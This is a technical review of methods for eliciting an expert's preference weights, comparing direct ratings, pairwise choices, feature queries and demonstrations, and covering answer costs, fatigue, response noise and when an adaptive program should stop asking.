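The linear model can't read free text, so the study doesn't show how well open-ended answers would work if a program turned them into evidence about the weights. GPT-4 predicted poorly from answers of A or B in 2024, but it is now several generations old, and a current model might do much better. The study is still useful because it separates how much information an answer contains from how much of it the program uses, which are easy to confuse.

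Handa and colleagues also asked people to rank the ten features by importance. They turned each person's ranking into weights in two ways, with equal steps and with steps that shrank exponentially, and neither predicted the person's choices well. Some of the loss comes from reducing weights to an order, since the order of the features in OPEN's own learned weights also predicted less accurately than the weights themselves. The word "importance" may have caused trouble too. A reader might call politics important because they avoid it, and a formula that gives every feature a positive weight would recommend political articles to them. Safety and economy don't have this problem, since everyone prefers a safer, more economical bridge. A ranking alone did quite well in the experiment on jobs, where the criteria also had an obvious good direction.

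The wording of the questions mattered a good deal. In another version, people saw OPEN's questions as raw lists of which features each article had, with a description of every feature, and had to work out what the options meant. The program learned much less, even though the questions were equally well chosen. One participant wrote, "I was thoroughly confused." A program that asks an engineer about "option (6.1, 2.3)" will probably cause the same confusion and learn less as a result.

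### Telling criteria apart

When a decision has many criteria, a direct question can fail because the expert calls nearly everything important. *Does technique matter* (van Til, Groothuis-Oudshoorn and colleagues, 2014) tested this with 60 Dutch and Canadian students, who imagined deciding which new treatments a health system should pay for. All the students rated 14 criteria, such as disease severity and cost to the health plan, from 1 to 5. Each student also weighted the criteria using one other format, with 15 students in each group.

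For the pairwise questions in this experiment, respondents compared criteria directly, using the Analytic Hierarchy Process scale. Comparing every pair of the 14 criteria would have taken 91 judgements, so the researchers grouped the criteria. For best-worst scaling, respondents saw four criteria at a time and chose the most and least important, 12 times.

The "spread" below is the weight of a student's most important criterion minus that of their least important one. If all 14 criteria counted equally, each weight would be 0.07 and the spread would be zero.

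| Format | Spread | Correlation with the same student's plain ratings | Students who preferred it to plain ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain 1-to-5 rating | 0.091 | – | – |
| 1-to-5 rating, criteria in groups | 0.064 | 0.53 | 66% |
| Ranking | 0.110 | 0.43 | 69% (with points) |
| Sharing 100 points | 0.100 | 0.50 | 69% (with ranking) |
| Comparing criteria in pairs | 0.156 | 0.45 | 74% |
| Best-worst scaling | 0.076 | 0.66 | 13% |

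van Til and colleagues recommend comparing criteria in pairs, because it separated the criteria most and students liked it. The separation is weaker evidence than it looks. A scale that runs to nine times as important will spread weights out more than one with five steps, as the researchers partly acknowledge, and the jobs experiment found that changing the numbers behind the same words changed the weights. A wide spread is good only if the expert's real priorities are that uneven. Nobody knew the students' real priorities, and most of the students had probably never thought about the question before.

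The result on acceptance is more useful, though Aloysius and colleagues found the opposite in 2006. Perhaps the details of the screen matter more than whether people rate or compare. The low score for best-worst scaling shows that people can dislike a format that consists only of simple choices, especially when they have to make 24 of them.

The moderate correlations matter most when there is one expert. Every format gave almost the same answer when the results were averaged over a group. When the researchers used the weights to value a growth hormone treatment for Turner syndrome, the average was between 45 and 47 per cent of the maximum in every format. Individual students' values ranged from 38 to 59 per cent when they compared criteria in pairs, but only from 43 to 47 per cent with best-worst scaling. A committee can therefore choose its format by convenience, but an engineer working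 alone can't count on other people's errors to cancel their own.

### The time an answer takes

Kwon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ProCompNav*, timed people answering questions from a robot that needed to find a particular object, such as one cabinet among several. In the first of two studies, 20 participants looked at a picture of the object and answered yes-or-no questions about it by pressing a button for yes, no or don't know, and open-ended questions by typing a reply. Each person did this for five objects.

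The median answer took 2.69 seconds with buttons and 9.25 seconds with typing. All 20 participants were faster with buttons and preferred them for most of the objects. Of the typed answers, 89 per cent had three words or fewer, and the median length was one word.

A yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit, and a typed answer took 3.4 times as long. A typed answer would therefore have to carry 3.4 bits to teach the program as much per second as a yes-or-no answer that carries the full bit. That is as much information as picking one of about eleven equally likely possibilities. A one-word answer to "What colour is it?" probably carries less, because most cabinets are brown, white or grey. A sentence that gives a safety limit the program had never considered could be worth far more than the extra seconds it takes to type.

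The robot was tested only in simulation, with a language model playing the user. It collected several candidate objects, then asked yes-or-no questions that split them into two groups, and discarded the group that didn't fit the answer. On one standard set of tasks, it found the right object 23.7 per cent of the time and asked 2.2 questions on average. A version that collected candidates the same way but asked open-ended questions about each one succeeded 17.5 per cent of the time and asked 4.1 questions on average. Most failures happened because the robot never saw the right object, not because of the questions it asked.

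Yes-or-no questions lost almost all of their advantage when some answers were wrong. When Kwon and colleagues reversed 20 per cent of the yes-or-no answers, the success rate fell from 23.7 to 17.1 per cent. When they changed the relevant detail in 20 per cent of the open-ended answers, the rate fell only from 17.5 to 16.9 per cent, because the rest of each reply was still correct. The robot permanently discards candidates after one answer, as the polyhedral methods do with weights. Keeping a probability for each candidate would probably have protected it from wrong answers.

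These results are about facts that people could see in a picture. An engineer choosing between two bridges has to think for longer than someone checking whether there is a television on top of a cabinet, so typing or pressing a button would take up a much smaller share of the engineer's time. The gap between the formats should then be proportionally smaller. In the news experiment, for instance, people reported about the same mental effort with open-ended questions as with pairwise ones. We also can't tell from these times how long an expert takes to state a weight, since a single number is as quick to type as "yes" once the expert has decided on it.

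### Starting with a stated weight and correcting it with choices

Both kinds of answer have errors, often different ones, so a program may do better to ask for both. In an early test of this in marketing research, *The Effectiveness of Alternative Preference Elicitation Procedures in Predicting Choice*, Huber and colleagues (1993) ran a large national study in the United States. They measured how many of a person's choices each method predicted, and how far off it was in predicting each product's share of all choices. Models that combined answers from different kinds of task consistently did better than models based on one. When people had no warm-up tasks first, Richard Johnson's adaptive conjoint method, which starts with direct ratings and then asks about pairs, also predicted choices better than judgements of whole products did. The two did equally well in some conditions, so practice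 may account for part of that advantage.

Averaging two estimates of a weight reduces random error. If their errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.2, the error of the average has a standard deviation of 0.14. Systematic errors may also cancel, because stated weights tend to be too even and choices tend to lean towards the main criterion. Combining the two could therefore bring the estimate closer to the expert's considered judgement. However, the expert may really be answering a different question in each case, and the average would then mix answers that don't measure the same thing.

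The usual way to combine them is to turn the stated weight into the prior. Consider again the engineer whose true weight is 0.4 but who says 0.6. The program gives each possible weight a probability according to how easily that engineer could have said 0.6:

probability of w ∝ e^(−(0.6 − w)² / 2s²)

Here s is the typical error the program assumes in stated weights. If s is 0.2, the weights 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 start with probabilities of 6, 26, 43 and 26 per cent. The program then asks the engineer to choose between A and B and updates these probabilities as usual. An engineer with a weight of 0.4 picks B 73 per cent of the time. The table shows the probability the program gives to the true weight.

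| How the program uses the stated weight | Before the choice | If the engineer picks B | If the engineer picks A | On average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 25% | 37% | 13% | 30% |
| Assumes a typical error of 0.2 | 26% | 51% | 11% | 40% |
| Assumes a typical error of 0.1 | 11% | 26% | 4% | 20% |

The stated weight was wrong but still helped, as long as the program didn't rely on it too heavily. With s at 0.2, one choice of B brings the mean weight down to 0.45, and the program correctly recommends B. With s at 0.1, the mean after the same choice is still 0.55, and the program recommends A. It would then take three choices of B, instead of one, to make 0.4 the most likely weight. A modeller who isn't sure how reliable an expert's numbers are should therefore err towards a larger s, since the program can make up for underrating a good answer with a few more choices, but may recommend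 the wrong bridge if it overrates a bad one.

Direct questions take little effort, because each criterion needs only one. The answers also help the program choose its first pairwise questions. Without them, a program with ten criteria has no information about which trade-offs are worth asking about, and it may use its early pairwise questions on criteria that the engineer could have dismissed in a sentence.

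OPEN uses the same design but takes its prior from GPT-4's ranking, and the reader's choices then correct that prior. The ranking requires no work from the reader, but Handa and colleagues didn't test the method without it, so it isn't clear how much the ranking contributed.

### Asking what decided the choice

A program can also ask, after each choice, which feature decided it. Chandrayee Basu, Mukesh Singhal and Anca Dragan proposed these feature queries for robots in 2018. They combined both answers in one model, so the program could select each question based on the information that the choice and the reason would provide together. In simulations and with real users, adding feature queries let the robot learn faster and behave more as people wanted.

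The bridge example shows where the extra information comes from. Everyone prefers (8, 8) to (3, 3), so asking for a choice between them teaches the program nothing about the weights. But the first bridge's lead has two parts, 5w from safety and 5(1 − w) from economy. Asking which part mattered more is asking whether w is above one half. If the engineer's answer follows the logistic curve, with the difference between the two parts as the lead, then:

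P(engineer names safety) = 1 / (1 + e^−(5w − 5(1 − w))) = 1 / (1 + e^−(10w − 5))

This is the same formula as for picking A over B. A pair that provided zero bits now provides 0.44. The follow-up adds nothing when the choice is between A and B, because safety is the only reason an engineer could have for picking A. The follow-up can add more when the two options differ on more criteria. Naming one criterion out of ten could provide up to 3.3 bits, several times what the choice provides.

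That maximum assumes that experts know why they chose, and the family doctors in Plymouth often didn't. A program should allow for more errors in the reasons than in the choices. If it does this by halving the lead in the formula, the follow-up to (8, 8) against (3, 3) still yields 0.18 bits, down from 0.44. Errors that always favour the same criterion are more dangerous, as when an engineer says "safety" after every choice because it sounds responsible.

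A criterion can be important to an engineer in general but contribute little to a particular comparison. Between bridges that score (8, 2) and (7, 7) on safety and economy, economy contributes more to the difference for any engineer whose weight on safety is below 0.83, even one who cares mostly about safety. An engineer who answers "safety" may be describing their general priorities to the program. "What made the bigger difference between these two bridges?" is therefore a better question than "What matters most to you?", for the same reason that swing weighting names the range.

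Asking the engineer for the reason behind a choice takes only a click if the program lists the criteria, and the engineer has just been thinking about them. This is probably the easiest addition to a pairwise question, provided that the program treats the reason as tentative evidence about the weights, which later choices can override.

### Starting from what the expert has already done

An engineer who has designed bridges for twenty years has already revealed a lot about their priorities through those designs. Robotics researchers use this kind of evidence when they have a person demonstrate a task before answering pairwise questions. The program treats the demonstration as a choice from everything the person could have done, updates its belief about the person's preferences, and uses that belief as the prior for the pairwise questions.

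Suppose the engineer once chose (9, 4) when (6, 8) and (2, 9) were also available. The rule for picking the best of several options gives that choice a probability of 4 per cent for an engineer with a weight of 0.2, and 18, 52 and 83 per cent for weights of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. If the four weights were equally likely at first, their probabilities become 2, 12, 33 and 53 per cent. Before asking the engineer anything, the program has reduced its uncertainty by 0.50 bits, slightly more than one answer to A against B provides.

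The calculation requires knowing which other options were available. If a planning rule had excluded (6, 8), choosing (9, 4) over (2, 9) would be much weaker evidence that the engineer favours safety, and the files may not mention the rule. Demonstrations also depend on people being able to show what they want, which pairwise questions don't require. Someone who steers a robot arm with a joystick produces a clumsy path, and the program can treat the clumsiness as a preference.

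In 2019, Malayandi Palan and colleagues tested combining demonstrations with pairwise questions to train robots. In simulations, the program needed far fewer pairwise questions when it started from demonstrations. In a study with people, users thought the robot learned what they wanted better from both than from demonstrations alone, and they preferred to train it with both. Merker and colleagues' method also discards the parts of a demonstration that are likely to mislead.

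Demonstrations take the most effort of the three additions if someone has to produce them specially, and almost none if they come from records. Old decisions are the obvious source for a busy expert, though an engineer should have the chance to say which ones they regret.

The order of the questions can change the answers in any mixed design. Van Til and colleagues found that students who ranked criteria, shared out points or compared criteria in pairs gave more even weights if they had already used another format. The earlier answers seem to have acted as an anchor. With 15 students in each group, the evidence is weak, but it casts doubt on the calculations in every mixed design, which treat each answer as independent evidence. For example, an engineer who has just said "0.6" may choose the bridge that fits that number. A program can reduce the risk by asking for a few choices before it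 asks for a number. It can still use the number as its prior, since Bayes' rule gives the same result in either order.

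## How many questions a busy expert can answer, and when to stop

Direct questions, choices and follow-ups all use up the same limited time, so before the interview the modeller should know roughly how many answers the problem needs. Counting gives a lower bound on the number of yes-or-no questions needed, however they are chosen.

### The fewest answers that could be enough

There are 2ⁿ possible sets of answers to n yes-or-no questions, so the program needs at least log₂ N answers to tell N possibilities apart. Suppose a model has five independent weights, each between 0 and 1, and the program has to find each one to within one part in 20. There are 20⁵ combinations, or 3.2 million. Telling them apart takes 21.6 bits, and each answer provides at most one, so the expert has to give at least 22 answers, even without making a mistake. If each answer provides only 0.44 bits, as the choice between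 A at (8, 2) and B at (3, 7) does at the start, the expert has to give about 49.

These figures are lower if the weights have to add up to one. Six criteria then have five free weights, and the weights can't all be large. In steps of 0.05, there are 53,130 ways to divide the total, so the minimum is 16 perfect answers, or about 36 answers at 0.44 bits each.

*Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves lower and upper limits on the average number of answers a program needs if it stops once its uncertainty about the weights is small enough. The lower limit generalizes the count above. The upper limit assumes that every answer provides at least a fixed amount of information. For five weights between −1 and 1, a typical error of 0.05 and at least 0.44 bits per answer, the formulas give an average of between 16 and 83 yes-or-no answers. The upper figure is optimistic because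 questions tend to become less informative as the program learns.

Choosing a design can take far fewer answers than learning all of the expert's weights. To choose one of 20 bridge designs, the program needs only 4.3 bits of information, or five comparisons answered without error. This works only if each answer can rule out about half the remaining designs, which is possible when a few weights determine the value of every design. If the program had to learn each design's value separately, each comparison would rule out only one design, and it would need 19 comparisons.

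### What consistent answers save

Comparing every pair of ten criteria takes 45 questions. Ten criteria have 3,628,800 possible orders, so sorting them could take as few as 22 questions, and a known sorting procedure never needs more than that. The procedure avoids the other 23 questions by assuming that the expert is consistent. If safety matters more to the engineer than economy, and economy more than appearance, the program doesn't ask the engineer to compare safety with appearance. Finding only the most important criterion takes nine questions, because each of the other nine must be judged less important than another criterion at least once.

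PAPRIKA, a method in commercial decision software, applies the same idea to whole options. Eight criteria with four levels each define 65,536 options and more than two billion pairs. About 100 million of these pairs need no answer, because one option is at least as good on every criterion. The program asks about pairs that differ on two criteria and skips any pair whose result follows from earlier answers. About 95 answers settle all the two-criterion pairs, and in simulations the resulting ranking was very close to the expert's full ranking. With five criteria and three levels each, about 25 answers are enough.

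The drawback is that the program never asks the questions that would expose a mistake. If the engineer mistakenly says that appearance matters more than safety, every conclusion that depends on this answer may be wrong. An expert who answers all 45 questions might say that safety beats economy, economy beats appearance and appearance beats safety, which shows that at least one answer is wrong. A modeller who relies on consistency should therefore reserve a few questions to check it.

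### What an answer costs

Simple questions take seconds to answer. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues timed crowd workers who judged whether words were positive or negative. Labelling one word took 4.4 seconds. Picking the most positive word from a list and labelling it took about 4 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per word on the list, and ranking the list took about 4.4 seconds per word. An engineer comparing two bridge designs will need longer, perhaps a minute if they differ on many criteria.

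Crowd workers are also cheap. Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, paid $1.80 for sessions that averaged 7.5 minutes, or $14.40 an hour. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, paid $12 an hour plus a $2 bonus. Neither rate would buy much of an engineer's time. If an engineer costs $120 an hour and takes a minute per answer, each answer costs $2 and 49 answers cost $98. That is very little compared with the price of a bridge, so the engineer's schedule and patience are more likely than the cost to limit the number of questions.

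Companies can get many answers from professionals by spreading the work out. Over several months, Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, collected more than 5,000 choices between pairs of molecules from 35 chemists at the drug company Novartis, an average of about 150 each. The researchers asked a vague question, which compound the chemist would follow up at an early stage, so that nobody would spend long on an answer.

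### Whether people get tired

Modellers often worry that a long interview will make the answers worse. Survey researchers check for this by estimating the scale, the constant that multiplies an option's lead in the Bradley-Terry rule. Tired or bored people answer more erratically, so the scale falls. If it fell from 1 to 0.5, an engineer with a one-point preference for A over B would pick A 62 per cent of the time instead of 73 per cent. The choice between A and B would provide 0.18 bits of information instead of 0.44.

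Much of the worry comes from one survey, which Mark Bradley and Andrew Daly analysed in 1994. It asked people to make up to 16 choices, and the constant fell significantly as they answered more questions. In *Not bored yet*, Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012) analysed several surveys from different countries, also with up to 16 choices, and found no clear downward trend in any of them. They concluded that the concern about fatigue was "possibly overstated". Allowing the constant to vary from one question to the next also had little or no effect on their main results.

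Their surveys showed the questions in random order, which is an advantage because if everyone gets the hardest questions last, the answers will become more erratic even if nobody is tired. An adaptive program creates this problem because its later questions tend to be harder to decide. A modeller who wants to measure fatigue in such an interview should add a few questions of fixed difficulty at random points.

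Other studies disagree about when fatigue begins, or whether it happens at all. Savage and Waldman's *Learning and fatigue during choice experiments* (2008) compared online and postal surveys. According to Hess and colleagues, answers got worse online but not by post, perhaps because people could take breaks from the paper form. Caussade and colleagues (2005) found that answers became more consistent over the first nine choices and less consistent after that. Bateman and colleagues (2008) found that the last of 16 answers was the most reliable. Bech and colleagues (2010) gave people surveys of different lengths. Those who made nine choices were more consistent than those who made five, but those who made 17 were slightly less consistent.

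About 15 choices therefore look fairly safe, at least for members of the public answering a well-designed survey. There is much less evidence about an interview of 49 choices. In a 1996 experiment with 96 choices, Brazell and Louviere found that consistency improved up to a point and then fell. Averages may also hide the fact that some people tire quickly, because others are still learning the task.

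### How often experts repeat their own answers

The simplest way to measure an expert's response noise is to ask the same question twice. Before their main study, Choung and colleagues ran two trial rounds with 9 and 14 chemists. Each round had 200 pairs of molecules plus 20 repeated ones, in a random order and with the sides sometimes swapped. Individual chemists gave the same answer to a repeated pair between 79 and 100 per cent of the time.

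This implies an error rate. If a chemist picks the less preferred molecule 12 per cent of the time, and each answer is independent, the two answers to a repeated question will match 79 per cent of the time. An answer to a yes-or-no question with that error rate provides at most 0.47 bits. Even the least consistent of these professionals could therefore provide about as much information per answer as the engineer does when choosing between A and B, if the program chose the questions well. But repeating a question reveals only random errors, not a habit such as always rejecting a good type of molecule.

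Chemists agreed less with each other than with their own earlier answers. Kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged about 0.6 when chemists repeated their own answers, but only 0.40 and 0.32 when different chemists judged the same pairs. A program that pools several experts' answers to save time may therefore learn a compromise that none of them holds. The main Novartis study pooled the answers of all 35 chemists as if they came from one person. Its predictions improved from a score of 0.6 after 1,000 answers to over 0.74 after 5,000, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and they were still improving when the study ended. The model was a neural network that described each molecule by more than 2,000 numbers, so it needed far more answers than a model with only a few weights would.

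Earlier studies, including *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist* (Kutchukian, Vasilyeva and colleagues, 2012), had found weak agreement when chemists picked compounds from longer lists. Choung and colleagues credit their better result partly to using pairs. That is plausible, but the studies also used different compounds and questions.

Some pairs in the trial rounds also wasted the chemists' time. Participants complained about "plague vs. cholera" pairs, in which both molecules contained a part known to be toxic, and the researchers removed such molecules before the second round. An engineer would probably have the same complaint about choosing between two bridges that are both below their safety limit.

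### Priorities that change during the interview

An expert whose answers change during the interview may have changed their mind rather than made a mistake. Hess and colleagues found that the relative importance of different attributes varied from one question to the next by more than changes in consistency could explain. They suggest that people may discover what they want as they answer. People also came to rely less on fixed tendencies to pick a particular option whatever its attributes. Bateman and colleagues found that when people put a price on unfamiliar goods, their first valuations had well-known inconsistencies, which disappeared after several rounds of practice.

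This is a problem for a program that counts early and late answers equally. Suppose an engineer focuses on cost at first and picks B over A twice. After thinking about what a failure would mean, they settle on a weight of 0.8 for safety and then pick the safer bridge three times. If the program started with equal probabilities for the four weights, it now assigns a probability of 5 per cent to 0.8 and 69 per cent to 0.6. If it ignored the first two answers, it would assign 68 per cent to 0.8.

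A few warm-up questions can reduce the problem. The modeller should fix them in advance, and the program should ignore the answers, even when choosing later questions, to avoid the bias described earlier. The program can also repeat an early question near the end. If the answer has changed, it should ask the engineer whether they made a mistake or changed their mind, because each needs a different correction.

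### Choosing questions by information per minute

If some questions take longer than others, the program should divide the information gain by the expected time. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues use this rule:

information rate = expected information gain / expected cost of the answer

The burden of answering can be measured in money or effort, but here it is measured in seconds. The rule was tested on a program that learned which words sound positive. The program described each word by 300 numbers, so it had 301 weights to learn. The table shows how many answers it needed to classify 75 per cent of the test words correctly when it chose which words to ask about. The last column is the total time, which is the number of answers multiplied by the time for each.

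| Question | Time per answer | Answers needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 seconds | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick one word from four and label it | 6.5 seconds | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four words and mark where the positive ones end | 17.3 seconds | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking reduced the number of answers by 85 per cent but the time by only about 42 per cent. Picking one word was slightly faster overall, so a modeller who counted only answers would have chosen the slower method. Longer lists changed the result. The information rate for ranking kept rising up to ten words, the longest list considered, while the rate for picking one word was highest with three. Choosing the format by information rate cut the total time by more than 57 per cent compared with labels alone.

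The times came from real people, but in the learning test, programs generated the answers from people's ratings of the words. Each participant in the timing study answered only 20 questions of each kind, plus a few attention checks. Nobody ranked words for 55 minutes, and someone who did would probably slow down or become careless. The researchers acknowledge that their model leaves out fatigue.

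For the bridges, ranking is a poor use of time. Ranking (8, 2), (6, 4) and (3, 7) provides 0.53 bits, only a fifth more than the 0.44 from choosing between the first and the last. Based on the times in the word study, ranking three items takes about two and a half times as long as picking one of two, so it would provide only half as much information per minute. Ranking helps less here than it can with 301 weights, because the extra comparisons mostly measure the one unknown weight again instead of measuring different things.

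### Preparing questions in batches

The expert's time also includes any waiting while the program works out the next question. Choosing many questions at once can reduce this waiting. Choung and colleagues updated their model after every 1,000 answers, so the chemists never had to wait for it to learn. To choose the next batch, the program sampled many pairs and predicted the result of each 100 times, switching off a random fifth of the network's units each time. It then selected the pairs whose predictions varied most.

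The disadvantage of a batch is that its questions may overlap, because the program chooses each one without knowing the answers to the others. For example, comparing (8, 2) with (3, 7) is equivalent to comparing (9, 3) with (4, 8). A program might put both questions in the same batch because each is worth 0.44 bits at the start, but once the engineer has answered one, the other is worth only 0.24 bits. To avoid such repetition, Choung and colleagues sorted the molecules into groups and allowed at most one comparison between any two groups in each batch.

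Batches suit a study with dozens of experts and thousands of answers. With a single engineer and 20 questions, asking in batches of five would lose much of the benefit of adapting each question to the previous answers. A pairwise question has only two answers, so the program can instead prepare the next question for each one while the engineer thinks.

### When to stop

The easiest rule is to ask a fixed number of questions, which lets the expert know how long the interview will take. But this wastes time if the expert's preferences are already clear, and may end the interview too soon if they aren't.

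Martín-Urcelay and colleagues stop asking questions when the volume of the region of plausible weights is small enough. A small volume can be misleading if the region is long and thin. If the typical errors in two weights are 0.5 and 0.005, the region has the same area as if both were 0.05, but the first weight is still almost unknown.

USERALIGN, a method by Pădurean and colleagues for personalising a language model's answers, stops asking questions when its current choice could not be much worse than any other option. The model first writes 20 replies to a question such as what to cook for dinner, or makes 40 images. The program then shows the user the candidate it currently ranks highest, next to the one that could beat it by the most under any weights that still fit the user's earlier answers. If that largest possible loss is below a chosen threshold, the program stops and returns the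 top candidate.

To keep the number of questions low, USERALIGN assumes that users never make mistakes, as the original polyhedral methods do. The researchers also tested a version that allows for mistakes. It is mathematically guaranteed to find a nearly ideal reply with 95 per cent confidence, but it needed many more questions in practice. They defend the no-mistakes assumption by arguing that people have clear and stable preferences in a short session about a single task. The assumption may be reasonable for a decision about dinner, where a mistake matters little, but it is risky for one about a bridge.

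In principle, the program should stop when the next answer is worth less than it costs. Suppose the engineer has to choose between (9, 5) and (3, 9), a point of utility is worth $1,000 to the client, and an answer costs $2. Asking the engineer to compare these two bridges is worth 0.36 points at the start, or about $360, so the program should ask. If the engineer picks (3, 9), a second question about the same trade-off is worth about 0.05 points, or $50, so the program should ask that too.

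If the engineer picks (9, 5), a second question is worth nothing on its own, because no single answer could change the recommendation. A program that looks only one question ahead would stop here. But two more answers together could change the recommendation, and they are worth about 0.06 points, or $64, for a cost of $4. A program that uses this rule should therefore check the combined value of several more answers before it stops. It also needs an estimate of what a point of utility is worth in dollars, which depends on the client's priorities.

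### Language models that stop too early

A language model can also learn when to stop by practising on simulated users. Pranav M R and colleagues studied this with requests for images. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed 1 to 15 details from each, and had a language model rewrite the rest as an ordinary request. An assistant, the small language model Qwen3-8B, then asked a simulated user about the missing details and wrote a full description. The researchers trained the assistant by rewarding it for each detail it recovered.

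When the assistant had to ask exactly one question per missing detail, it recovered 27.7 per cent of the details before training and 78.2 per cent after. Without questions, it recovered about the same share before and after training (14.8 and 13.6 per cent), so the improvement came from better questions rather than better guesses.

The researchers then let the assistant decide when to stop and allowed it up to twice as many questions. The trained assistants, one of which had practised on users who might stop answering, asked 0.5 to 4.8 fewer questions on average than before and recovered 7.2 to 13.3 percentage points less. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of questions, the difference in recovery was no longer significant. This suggests that the assistants lost information mainly by stopping too early.

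A likely reason is that training never rewarded the assistants for deciding well whether to continue, because either the number of questions was fixed or the user ended the conversation. Language models might still be able to learn when to stop, but the result shows that learning to ask good questions doesn't automatically teach them how many to ask. Until someone trains a model for that, a fixed minimum number of questions would be a sensible precaution.

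### From simulated experts to people

Pranav M R and colleagues also tested their assistant on 76 people. Each person saw six photographs, wrote a request for an image to match each one, and answered as many questions as they liked, up to 15. The trained assistant produced significantly better matches than the untrained one, as it had with simulated users. The gains in similarity were smaller than in the simulations, but the two tests aren't strictly comparable because people wrote their own requests.

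The simulations did not predict how many questions people would answer. Simulated users ran out of patience at random, with a chance that grew as the conversation went on. Real people answered 2.8 questions on average from the trained assistant and 4.9 from the untrained one. The researchers suspect that people stop when they feel they have said enough. The number of questions alone would have been a poor measure of effort, because each question and answer was longer with the trained assistant. People read and wrote more in total with it (267 words instead of 195) but finished sooner (in 7.3 minutes instead of 8.9).

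Pădurean and colleagues compared their method with choosing pairs at random in a study of 960 crowd workers. Half of the participants played a character described to them, much as a language model had in the simulations, and half answered according to their own taste. Everyone answered a fixed number of questions, so only the simulations tested the stopping rule. At the end, participants compared the reply chosen for them with the language model's standard reply. The table shows how often they preferred the reply chosen for them.

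| Task | USERALIGN | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Food, playing a character, 10 answers | 89% | 78% |
| Food, own taste, 10 answers | 86% | 77% |
| Images, playing a character, 20 answers | 90% | 82% |
| Images, own taste, 20 answers | 82% | 79% |

The method's advantage was smaller when people used their own taste, especially for images. Each figure came from only 120 sessions, so a gap of three points could easily be due to chance. A character described in a short text probably has simpler and more consistent preferences than a real person, which makes those preferences easier to learn. Simulations that use such characters may therefore exaggerate how much careful selection helps.

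Most simulated experts in this field are simpler still, because they answer from the same formula that the program uses to interpret the answers. Tests with them can show that a method works when its assumptions are true. They provide good evidence about computing time, and reasonable evidence about which of two ways of choosing questions learns faster. They can't show how many questions an engineer will answer, how long the answers will take, or whether the engineer will like the final recommendation. In the slider experiments, for example, simulated drivers placed the slider far more precisely than people do, and people didn't clearly prefer what the robot learned from the slider.

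A small pilot with real experts can make the simulations more realistic. By having five engineers each answer 20 questions, including a few repeats, the modeller could roughly estimate the response noise, the time per answer and when people want to stop. The modeller can then build these estimates into the simulated expert before running thousands of simulated interviews.

Language models that stand in for experts need a similar check against choices that real experts have already made. *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* compares language models with chemists on 1,000 of the Novartis pairs. The chemists often disagreed with one another and sometimes with themselves, so a model can't realistically be expected to match them perfectly. It is more useful to test whether the model predicts a particular chemist's choices better than a colleague would.
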